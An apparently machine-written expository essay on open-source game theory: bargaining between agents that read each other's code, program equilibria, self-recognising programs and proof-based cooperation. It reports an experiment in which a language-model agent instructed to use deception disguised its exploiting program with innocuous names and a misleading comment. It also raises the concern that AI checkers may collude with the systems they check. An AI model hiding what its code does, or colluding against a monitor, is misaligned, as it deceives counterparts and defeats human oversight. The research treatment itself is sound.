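# Cartesian and Embedded Models of Bargaining Between Agents That Read Each Other's Source Code

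## Agents outside the world, agents inside it, and the bargaining problem

Open-source game theory is the study of agents that can read each other's source code before they act. In ordinary game theory, a player has a set of actions and beliefs about the other players. An open-source player can also read the other players' decision procedures and base its action on them. Theorists first used the idea to model commitments among institutions and software. People can now run such games, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), where language models write programs that receive the opponent's source code as input and adapt to it.

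Bargaining looks like a promising use for agents' ability to read each other's source code. Deals that would benefit both sides fall through when each misjudges what the other will accept, and an agent that has read its counterpart's code is less likely to misjudge it. But game theory, like most decision theory, places the agent outside the world it acts on, while an agent whose code sits in the other party's memory is part of that world. It is therefore an open question whether the standard mathematics can describe such agents, or whether a theory of them has to start by treating them as part of the world.

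### Agents outside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the standard picture through Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. The game is a function that takes button presses as input and outputs pixels. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing instead. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

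Reinforcement learning theory formalizes this picture as two maps, the agent's policy and the environment. A history is the record of all the agent's past actions and percepts (observations and rewards). The policy takes a history and returns a probability for each possible next action. The environment takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible next percept. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call an agent of this kind "decoupled", and Demski and Garrabrant call it "dualistic". The most common name is "Cartesian", after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. A Cartesian agent is modeled as separate from its environment and linked to it only by fixed channels for observations and actions.

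*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives the example of an agent that interacts with the world only through a computer. Its observations are the images a 1080 by 1920 monitor can display, and its actions are keystrokes and mouse movements. One map leads from the state of the universe to the screen, a second from the screen to the agent's internal state, a third from the internal state to an action, and a fourth from the action back to the universe. Any image can appear on the screen, but nothing in the universe can change the map from internal states to actions.

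The pure case of a Cartesian agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a formal ideal of general intelligence. AIXI considers every computable environment, representing each as a program. A program of length ℓ bits gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter than another counts for 1,024 times as much. AIXI discards programs that would have produced different percepts from the ones it has seen. It uses the rest to plan ahead to its horizon, averaging over what the environment might do at each of its turns and picking the best action at each of its own, and then takes the first action of the best plan. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that this is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher expected reward under the same weights, though one may do better in a particular environment. AIXI is not computable, but the environments it considers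 all are, so it cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI to bargain with.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because its policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025) illustrates the resulting problem with a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where some rooms have enough radiation to flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. If AIXI ran the robot, it would never learn to stay out of those rooms, and would plan to behave properly each time it went back in, because AIXI plans its own actions and does not predict them.

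Reading source code causes a problem at the same point in the model, even without radiation. Suppose two negotiators both open by demanding half, but only one of them would settle for less under pressure. Their histories so far are identical, so an environment that takes only histories and actions as inputs has to treat them alike. But a counterpart that has read their code will treat them differently, because it responds to the policy itself, including what the policy would do in situations that never arise. The environment is then no longer a function of histories and actions. Game theorists' standard fix is the program game, which treats the program itself as the action and so makes the environment a function of its inputs again.

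### Agents inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, is playing real life. An embedded agent like Emmy is part of the world she reasons about, and Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which this sets her apart from Alexei:

- she has no well-defined input and output channels;
- she is smaller than her environment;
- she can reason about herself and improve herself;
- she consists of parts similar to those of the environment.

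They warn against treating these four conditions as separate. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, and then it is no longer clear which output counts as "the" action. So the difference in size alone can destroy the channels.

All four bear on bargaining. A counterpart who reads Emmy's code learns things that she never sent through any output channel. Because she is smaller than her world, she cannot hold an accurate and detailed model of it, including of a counterpart who may be modelling her. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalises this size limit by defining the agent as an automaton inside the environment's state space. The automaton's capacity cannot exceed the size of its finite internal state space. Because Emmy is made of ordinary parts, other people can also copy her, edit her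 or run her on their own machines.

Emmy's ability to reason about herself causes the oddest difficulty. Alexei compares actions by feeding different inputs to the same function. Emmy has no such function. She will take only one action, and which one she takes is a fact about the world she is part of, so it is hard to say what it means for that action to be better than the ones she won't take.

The most extreme embedded model is Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's space-time embedded intelligence. As Hibbard (2014) explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the environment computes the agent and may replace its program with a new one at every time step, so nothing of the Cartesian model remains. But the model makes no assumption about how the universe produces agents, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. The trade-off is general.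 Alexei's theory is more or less finished, whereas *Embedded Agency* is, by its own description, an informal survey of obstacles. Anyone who replaces the Cartesian model with the embedded one therefore needs a reason to exchange a calculation for a set of open problems.

### Three meanings of "embedded"

Part of the confusion in this area comes from the word "embedded". People call an agent embedded when it predicts its own actions, when it reasons about its own code, or when its model of the world gives no special place to its observations and actions. An agent can have any one of these properties without the others.

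Self-prediction is the mildest departure from the Cartesian model. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues hold beliefs about "universes", where a universe is an environment together with the agent's own policy. Such an agent is uncertain about its next action in the same way that it is uncertain about its next percept. If it thinks another agent works much as it does, its own choice becomes evidence about the other's. Actions and percepts are still clearly labelled and arrive in the usual order.

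*Embedded Agency* uses the five-and-ten problem to show how badly reasoning about one's own code can go. An agent that wants money must take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It has its own source code and the source code of its simple universe, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that the five yields more, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten.

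Suppose the agent proved the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". It would then take the five, which would make the sentence true. The first half would be correct, and the second half would be true because in logic a conditional with a false condition is true. The agent can therefore prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars. Its logic contains no error, but it has no sensible way to work out what would happen if it did something that its own code rules out.

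A self-predicting agent that reads its own code faces a similar problem. It may become nearly certain of its next action, and the expected value of an action with probability zero is undefined because calculating it means dividing by zero. Wyeth points out that a suitable prior avoids this by giving every finite history a positive probability. Wyeth leaves open what such an agent does as the probabilities get very small.

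The most thorough departure is the physicalist one. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) starts from the fact that modern physics gives no observer a privileged role. A Cartesian agent that uses physics therefore also needs "bridge rules", which translate, for example, a quantum wavefunction into the pixel values of the agent's camera, and the agent's motor signals back into physics. These rules make every hypothesis longer and give the agent's own viewpoint too much weight. All the pixels going black is a very simple event as seen from the camera, so a hypothesis on which the laws of nature change at that moment adds little complexity for a Cartesian agent, even though covering a camera with a towel should be no reason to expect those laws to change. A physicalist agent is an embedded agent that gives its own observations and actions no special status and has to work out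 where in the universe its program is running.

Limited computing power is often grouped with these, but it is better treated separately. Wyeth argues that some problems of embeddedness, such as an environment that corrupts the agent's code, have nothing to do with how fast the agent can think. Reflective AIXI, an enlarged version of AIXI, can reason about worlds containing agents like itself while still having unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent approach to embeddedness, but it hardly qualifies by Demski and Garrabrant's list, since it is not small relative to its world. The disagreement is partly about what "embeddedness" means, but the distinction matters in practice for bargaining, because faster machines will not remove a difficulty that remains even with unlimited computing power.

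### The bargaining problem

Two parties have a bargaining problem when both can gain from an agreement, they disagree about which agreement to make, and neither can impose one on the other. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) assumes that both parties are highly rational and defines a solution as the amount of satisfaction each should expect from the situation. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) gives two ways to reach a solution. The first is to write down axioms that any reasonable solution should satisfy and show that only one outcome satisfies them. The second is to model the negotiation as a game in which each player chooses moves alone. Agents with source code require the second approach because their programs need moves to choose between.

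The programs play a base game, which consists of the moves and payoffs. The demand game is a simple base game for bargaining. Two players divide 100 units, and each demands 40, 50 or 60 without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to at most 100, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column demands 40 | Column demands 50 | Column demands 60 |
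|---|---|---|---|
| **Row demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Row demands 50** | 50, 40 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **Row demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing only their own. The best reply to a demand of 40 is 60, the best reply to 50 is 50, and the best reply to 60 is 40, since anything higher leaves both players with nothing. So the game has three equilibria in which nobody randomises: 40/60, 50/50 and 60/40. All three are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Two demands of 40 are safe but leave 20 units unclaimed.

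Each player's maximin payoff, the most they can guarantee whatever the other does, is 40, because demanding 40 always succeeds and either higher demand can end in nothing. Randomising does not help. In one equilibrium, each player demands 40 two times in three and 60 one time in three. Each then expects exactly 40, the same as from always demanding 40, and one encounter in nine ends with both demanding 60 and getting nothing.

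The game is a useful test because two rational players can both demand 60 and get nothing, even though this outcome is not an equilibrium. A player who expects the other to demand 40 is right to demand 60, and both players may hold that false expectation. Every demand in the game is the best reply to some demand, so rationality alone does not rule out any of them.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, the favourite example of open-source game theory, is different in this respect. Each player either cooperates or defects. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues,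 2026) sets out, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The players have to find a way to trust each other, whereas players in the demand game might trust each other completely and still disagree about who gets the 60.

### What a model has to get right

Suppose each player in the demand game chooses one of two programs. *Firm* demands 60 whatever the other program is. *Flexible* reads the other program, demands 40 if it is Firm, and demands 50 otherwise. Whether ordinary game theory models this situation correctly depends on which of three things one wants from the model.

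One is the outcome for each pair of programs. Firm against Flexible gives 60 and 40, two copies of Flexible give 50 each, and two copies of Firm give nothing. Duclaux and colleagues write this as a map from pairs of programs to pairs of actions. As long as both programs halt, anyone with the two listings can compute the outcome, whether they think of the programs as inside the world or outside it.

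Another is the reasoning each side uses to choose its program. A side does better by choosing Firm against Flexible and Flexible against Firm. A Cartesian model evaluates a switch between them while holding the opponent's program fixed. That seems right if the two sides chose independently, but it is at least open to dispute if the same reasoning produced both programs, because any argument that leads one side to Firm will also lead the other to Firm.

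The third is how each side forms its beliefs. In an equilibrium, each side's choice is a best response to the other's, but this doesn't explain how either side could have known what the other would submit. A bargainer may have to learn about a counterpart that is learning about it at the same time. It may also be unsure whether the code it has read is the code that will run, or which of several computers is running its own code.

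A model can succeed at the first of these tasks and fail at the other two. The outcomes for Firm and Flexible would be the same even if both sides had drawn their programs at random.

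## Program games: source-code reading as an ordinary game

The outcomes for Firm and Flexible depended only on which two programs met. A defender of ordinary game theory can therefore treat each player's move as the choice of a program instead of a demand. However closely the programs read each other, no one then has to model an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

### The program as the move

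A program game starts from a base game and a set of allowed programs for each player. Each program takes the opponent's source code as input and outputs an action in the base game, or a probability for each action. If player 1 submits program p and player 2 submits program q, their actions are p(q) and q(p), and player 1's payoff is u₁(p(q), q(p)), where u₁ is that player's payoff function in the base game. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs (p\*, q\*) from which neither player gains by replacing only their own. For player 1 this means that, for every allowed program p,

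u₁(p(q\*), q\*(p)) ≤ u₁(p\*(q\*), q\*(p\*)),

and the same goes for player 2. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the strategies happen to be programs. In the base game, a player who switches demands changes only their own demand. In the program game a switch from p\* to p can change both actions, because q\* reads the new program. Every new equilibrium comes from this difference.

The definition works only if every pair of programs produces an action. To ensure this, Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used a programming language without loops, so that every program halts, and gave a very bad payoff to anyone who submits a malformed program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows programs that run forever but assigns them a default action, such as defecting. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs that all halt on one another.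 They also require each set to include the constant programs, which always play the same action regardless of input. As a result, every pure equilibrium of the base game is also an equilibrium of the program game. For example, if the opponent's program always demands 50, no program does better against it than one that also demands 50.

We can now add a third program, *Twin*, to Firm and Flexible from the previous section. Twin demands 50 if the other program's text is identical to its own, and 60 otherwise.

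| | Firm | Flexible | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |
| **Flexible** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **Twin** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |

Two copies of Flexible split the units equally, but they are not in equilibrium, since either player could switch to Firm and get 60. Two copies of Twin are in equilibrium. Twin demands 60 from any other program, including those not in the table, so a player who switched could get at most 40, by demanding 40. Twin's weakness is that it fails to reach a deal with Flexible, which asks for half. Twin would have given half to a copy of itself, but because the two texts differ, it demands 60 and both players get nothing.

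### Programs that recognise themselves

Twin is a bargaining version of the oldest program in this literature. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) describes a program called MIRROR that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else. R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper, which Howard found just as his article was going to print. Later papers, including *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), call such programs CliqueBots.

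Howard was trying to make sense of Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument for cooperation. Rapoport reasoned that two fully rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision, so each is in effect choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and ought to cooperate. This argument raises questions about free will and backward causation. Howard avoided them by replacing the players with programs that can read each other, an idea from the game theorist Ken Binmore. MIRROR compares the text of the two programs, which requires no theory of what its twin will decide.

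Howard imagined a tournament in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2 points and mutual defection pays each 1. Five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play every other entrant once. A defector gets 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A MIRROR gets 2 points against each of the other four MIRRORs and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

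Howard's program has two parts, and the second quotes the first. This lets the program specify its own full text without needing an endless series of copies within copies. It checks that the opponent's first part matches the quotation, and that the rest of the opponent's text consists of the same words in quotation marks. The article's appendix does this in 37 lines of BASIC.

The programs could compare only the subroutines they use for the Prisoner's Dilemma and be very different in everything else. This was Howard's reply to the objection that two players with the same program are really one player, with no dilemma to solve. Howard also pointed out that one could write two different programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves, so the equilibrium does not depend on the players being alike. In the demand game, P could demand 60 from Q while Q demands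 40 from P, and both could demand 60 from everyone else.

Comparing programs as text depends on exact wording, however. Howard noted that adding a few spaces to the listing produces a new program that recognises its own copies but rejects the original. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two charitable funds managed by AI systems. Each system may contain code specific to its own fund's causes, so their texts would not match even if both funds wanted to cooperate. Programs that prove things about each other or simulate each other can tolerate such differences.

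Conitzer and Oesterheld note that Ariel Rubinstein presented the exact-copy equilibrium again in 1998. Tennenholtz developed it into a general theory in 2004 and traced the idea to John von Neumann's early work on computer design, in which a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

### The folk theorem

In game theory, a folk theorem describes the range of payoffs that equilibria can support. The best-known ones concern repeated games. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) recounts that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave each of them at least as well off as the others could force them to be. This works because a player who cheats can expect punishment in later rounds. Program games work without repetition, because the opponent's program finds the deviation in the code and punishes it in the same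 round.

By Tennenholtz's theorem, a pair of payoffs in a two-player game can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and gives each player at least their maximin payoff. A pair is feasible if the players can produce it in the base game with some pair of strategies, each randomising independently if at all.

The proof generalises Twin. It uses a program that stores the pair of strategies that produces the desired payoffs and, for each player, a punishment strategy that holds the other player's payoff as low as possible. The program compares the opponent's text with its own. If they match, it plays its part of the desired pair; otherwise, it plays the punishment strategy. When both players submit this program, they get the desired payoffs. A player who submits anything else is punished and, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, can get no more than their maximin payoff, so neither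 player gains by switching. No equilibrium can give a player less than their maximin payoff, because they can always submit a constant program that plays their maximin strategy.

In the demand game, the punishment is a demand of 60, which limits the other player to 40. Six pairs of demands give both players at least 40. Three of them (60/40, 50/50 and 40/60) are already equilibria of the base game. The other three (40/40, 40/50 and 50/40) leave units unclaimed. Two copies of "demand 40 if your code equals mine, else 60" are in equilibrium, even though they waste 20 units, because a deviator would also get at most 40. The folk theorem therefore achieves less in bargaining than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where reading code makes mutual cooperation a new equilibrium. In the demand game, as long as nobody randomises, reading code adds only wasteful equilibria, because every efficient outcome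 was already an equilibrium. The theorem does not determine which of these equilibria the players would choose.

The condition that players randomise independently also matters. Suppose the players want to average 55 and 45 by tossing a coin between 60/40 and 50/50. If each program tosses its own coin, player 1 will sometimes demand 60 while player 2 demands 50, and both will get nothing. Tennenholtz's theorem therefore doesn't cover this split. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) notes that Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem that covers correlated play. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) explains that in their model the programs are deterministic and the designers randomise when they choose them.

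In the demand game, for example, each designer could toss a fair coin and write the result into the program. Each program reads both results. If they match, player 1's program demands 60 and player 2's demands 40. If they differ, both demand 50. Against a program that departs from this scheme, either program demands 60. Neither designer can change the odds by choosing a result instead of tossing, because the other's coin still makes a match 50% likely. Under the scheme, player 1 expects 55 and player 2 expects 45, and either would do worse by submitting a program that departs from it.

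### Six premises

Written out as an argument, the case for treating source-code reading as an ordinary game rests on six premises:

1. Each pair of programs gives a definite output.
2. Both players fix their programs before either program reads the other.
3. The two players choose independently.
4. Each player can hold beliefs that include the program the other really submits.
5. The code each side sees is the code that runs, and reading or running it changes nothing else.
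6. Each program runs once, and payoffs depend only on the actions.

Premises 1, 5 and 6 are enough to give a payoff table. If each pair of programs has a definite output, every cell of the table contains a pair of actions. If the visible code is the code that runs, and reading it has no side effects, the two submitted programs determine the players' cell. If each program runs once and only actions matter, the actions in that cell determine the payoffs. Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Fortnow, for example, reduces payoffs according to how long the programs compute. Payoffs then no longer depend on actions alone, but each pair of programs still has definite payoffs, so the result is still a game.

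Premises 2 and 3 justify looking for Nash equilibria in that table. Checking that two copies of Twin are in equilibrium means replacing the row player's program while keeping the column player's the same. The row player really has this option only if the column player's program is already settled and won't change in reply (premise 2), and the two choices don't vary together, which was the worry about Firm and Flexible (premise 3).

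Premise 4 is about how players reach an equilibrium. To arrive at a pair of Twins by reasoning, each player must be able to consider that the other might submit Twin and work out what would happen then. Critch and colleagues doubt that designers can usually do this. They point out that even the outcome of a single game between two fully specified programs can be hard to foresee, and that it makes little sense to model designers as in equilibrium when they cannot foresee it.

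One of their simpler examples is a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof, below some maximum length, that its opponent will defect. With a maximum of ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because proving that the opponent will defect takes more than ten characters. With a maximum of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. A designer who understood the idea of the program but had not worked through the numbers would wrongly expect it to defect in the first case.

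### The designer as the Cartesian agent

The program game still contains a Cartesian agent, but that agent is now the program's designer. Conitzer and Oesterheld, who call the two players Alice and Bob, explicitly adopt the outside standpoint of the people who submit the programs rather than that of the programs. Alice's only action is to submit a text. All the reading, comparing and demanding then happens in the environment, like the events in Alexei's video game after he presses a button.

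This is a strong defence of the standard mathematics. Emmy was hard to model because others could read her, copy her and run her on their own machines. If Emmy is something Alice made, these are just facts about an object in Alice's environment, and Cartesian models put no limit on how strange such objects can be.

The drawback is that the theory can be used to advise Alice but not Emmy. Conitzer and Oesterheld write that the approach "sidesteps the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason". They accept that this may be appropriate, since people who build AI systems are in Alice's position. But they would also like a theory for the agent itself, ideally one that would let a learning system discover on its own that it can use such a program.

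This reframing can be repeated. If Alice turns out to be a program that Bob can read, then whoever wrote Alice becomes the player, and Alice becomes part of that player's move. The repetition stops only at a chooser whose deliberation the other side cannot read, such as a person who writes code in private. The original problem remains for an AI system that writes its own successor while its counterpart holds a copy of its weights, because the counterpart can read its deliberation.

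### Machine-checked outcomes and partly visible code

Duclaux and colleagues published the most thorough treatment of program games so far in November 2026. The theory takes up about 159,000 lines of Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of those lines over two months. The programs they study search for proofs about each other, up to a maximum length k, and establishing what a given pair will do can take a long argument.

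Critch and colleagues posed the game between DupocBot and CupodBot as an open problem. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem with a logic in which exchanging the two words in any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together, so the programs always play opposite actions. If DupocBot cooperated, it would have found a proof that CupodBot cooperates too. The logic proves only true statements, so both would cooperate, which contradicts their playing opposite actions. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k.

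Other pairs are harder to analyze, because a program sometimes needs to prove that another program's search failed, and that proof may be longer than the limit on the search itself. In the main library of eight programs, the outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved question about how long such proofs have to be. Both pairings have a definite outcome for each k, since the searches are finite, so premise 1 holds. Premise 4 is less secure, because a designer can't plan around an outcome that nobody knows how to work out. Duclaux and colleagues did their calculations under both possible answers.

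With those eight programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate, and in the second, both always defect. The third is a single equilibrium in which the players mix between programs and both cooperate 11 times in 18. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation, and 95.9% did under the other answer to the open question. A population can reach an equilibrium this way without anyone holding beliefs about anyone else's program, but two parties negotiating a single deal have neither a population nor the many encounters this process requires.

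The paper also relaxes premise 5 by letting code be only partly visible. Each program receives a signal that depends on the opponent's actual program and gives probabilities for which program it is facing. The signal can range from identifying the opponent's program exactly to revealing nothing. Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but plays whatever action they like. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the pure program equilibria then lead to exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the base game. For the demand game, that would leave 60/40, 50/50 and 40/60 and eliminate the three wasteful outcomes.

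Between the extremes, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma appears suddenly as transparency increases. Duclaux and colleagues measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. They also vary how probable it must be that the opponent is one a program would cooperate with before the program cooperates. In one experiment, the signal reflected how similarly programs behave, and the required probability was 80%. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. A transparency of 0.14 was enough when the programs required only 50%, and full transparency was necessary when they required certainty.

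Partial transparency hardly changes the mathematics of the program game. The signal is a function of the submitted program, so each pair of programs still has a definite payoff. In this respect, the Cartesian model needs less than premise 5 requires. Duclaux and colleagues worry more about too much cooperation than too little. When one AI system is supposed to check another's work, cooperation between the two is collusion, and whoever sets up the arrangement may want them to know less about each other. The experiments all use the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they don't measure how transparency affects a dispute over who gets the 60.

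### Language models as designers

Human theorists wrote or selected nearly all the programs discussed so far. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models write the programs, so their experiments are a real case of a chooser that is separate from the code it submits. The opponent's program could read the submitted Python code, but not the model's weights or the plan the model had written beforehand.

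A designer has to predict what a program will do, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can do this. They took 239 published strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It was still right 84.2% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. But the test covers only a yes-or-no question about one very simple opponent, while a designer in a program game needs to know how a program responds to every program it might plausibly meet.

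In the main experiment, two agents running on the model Kimi-K2 played ten meta-rounds. In each, both agents wrote a strategy in words and turned it into a program, and the two programs then played ten rounds of a base game. From the second meta-round on, each agent could study the code its opponent had submitted in the previous one. The programs could also read each other's current code while they played. The two base games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

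The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to use deception where it helped. Another language model classified the programs they wrote. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and seldom tried to exploit it. The deceptive agents tried exploitation most often, and only they made much use of feints. Those told only to maximise their score mixed attack and defence. The deceptive agents did not outscore their opponents by much, and agents of all three kinds generally scored highest against cooperative opponents.

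The programs did most of their code reading in the first meta-round. After that they relied more on the history of play, while the agents kept adapting to each other. In meta-rounds two to ten, the judge found no link between an agent's new program and the opponent's previous one in only 9.9% of cases. Much of the reading had therefore moved from the programs to the agents, which studied the old code and wrote new programs in response. Premise 2 still describes each individual meta-round, since both agents finished their programs before either program ran. It doesn't describe the series, in which a program also gives the opponent information for its next move, but an ordinary repeated game can represent that.

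One deceptive agent saw from this information that its opponent in the Coin Game always followed the same greedy rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply, with the prediction hidden behind harmless-looking function names and a comment describing the program as a slightly improved greedy rule. The displayed code would have been the code that ran, as premise 5 requires. The disguise was meant to make it hard for a reader to form correct beliefs about what the code does, which premise 4 assumes a reader can do.

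Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether models could avoid the fragility of programs that cooperate only with exact copies. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with *similar* programs, and had it write the two sides' programs separately. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and once both had cooperated, they did so again 305 times out of 306. It is unclear how much of this was due to similarity, because the instructions also suggested cooperating in the first round and copying the opponent's last move whenever the analysis of the code was inconclusive. Two programs that did only that would cooperate throughout.

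Premise 3 fits these experiments least well. Both designers in a match were the same model, and in some matches they also had the same objective. When one model writes both programs from nearly the same instructions, whatever leads it to write one program differently may well lead it to write the other differently too.

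## Programs that predict each other without looping forever

Twin splits the units equally only with exact copies of itself. A natural improvement is a program that runs its opponent's code, with its own code as the input, and responds to the resulting demand instead of the opponent's text. If that demand is 50 or less, the program demands 50; otherwise, it demands 60. Unlike Twin, it reaches an even split with Flexible. But when two copies of it meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end, so neither ever makes a demand.

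This pair violates the first premise of the program game, that each pair of programs gives a definite output. Either fix from the previous section, a ban on loops or a default action, would restore the premise. But if the default is a demand of 60, two programs designed to split equally both get nothing. Programs that can predict their own copies and still finish would be better. Theorists have found that they can write such programs by replacing the simulation with a search for a proof or by letting the simulation stop at random.

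### Proofs instead of simulations

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues presented the proof-based approach in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for the proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. Assuming this system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

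Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both must defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports having seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists face the question of what two FairBots do. All of them, Critch included, got it wrong at first.

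The reason is Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem. Write ⊢ P for "the system proves P", and □P for the sentence, within the system, that P is provable. The theorem is:

if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

In words, if the system can prove that P is true if P is provable, then it can prove P. By Löb's theorem, a system can therefore prove □P → P only for sentences P that it can prove anyway, even though □P → P only expresses trust in its own proofs. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, so a system that proved its own consistency would also prove that 0 = 1. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

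To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The first program cooperates if B is provable, and anyone can check this from its code. So ⊢ (□B → A).
2. For the same reason, ⊢ (□A → B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. Combining this with the first two steps gives ⊢ (□(A and B) → (A and B)).
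4. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ (A and B).

Both A and B are therefore provable, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The argument uses only what each program does when it finds a proof, so their source code need not match. FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues note that they can do so even if they use different formal systems.

Critch and colleagues explain how the argument behind Löb's theorem replaces an endless series of proofs about the other program's proofs with one sentence that refers to itself. Let C be "both programs cooperate". Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then C". Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that Ψ is provable, and these two results together give a proof of C. A proof of C makes the programs cooperate, so if Ψ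 is provable, then C is true. Ψ is equivalent to that statement, so this reasoning is a proof of Ψ. Ψ is therefore provable, and C follows.

### Proofs of limited length

No one could run the original FairBot, because no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether it has a proof. Critch's version, which is the same program as DupocBot from the previous section, searches only for proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. This search always ends, so the program gives an output against every opponent, even one that runs forever.

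Löb's theorem does not apply directly to such a program, because it places no limit on how long the proofs may be. Critch therefore proved a bounded version. Let □ₙP mean that P has a proof of at most n characters. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a computable limit on proof length that grows faster than the logarithm of k. (This growth condition assumes that translating proofs into arithmetic lengthens them only in proportion.) Then:

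if ⊢ (for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)), then for some number K, ⊢ (for all k > K, p(k)).

For FairBots, p(k) is the statement that two copies with limit k cooperate, and f(k) = k. It follows from the code that a proof of p(k) within the limit would make p(k) true, so p(k) holds for every sufficiently large k.

The logarithm comes from the number of digits needed to write k. A single proof of fixed length covers all large values of k, and applying it to a particular value adds little more than that value's digits. Raising the limit k from a million characters to a billion adds only three digits. Beyond some point, the limit is therefore much larger than the length of the proof the programs need to find.

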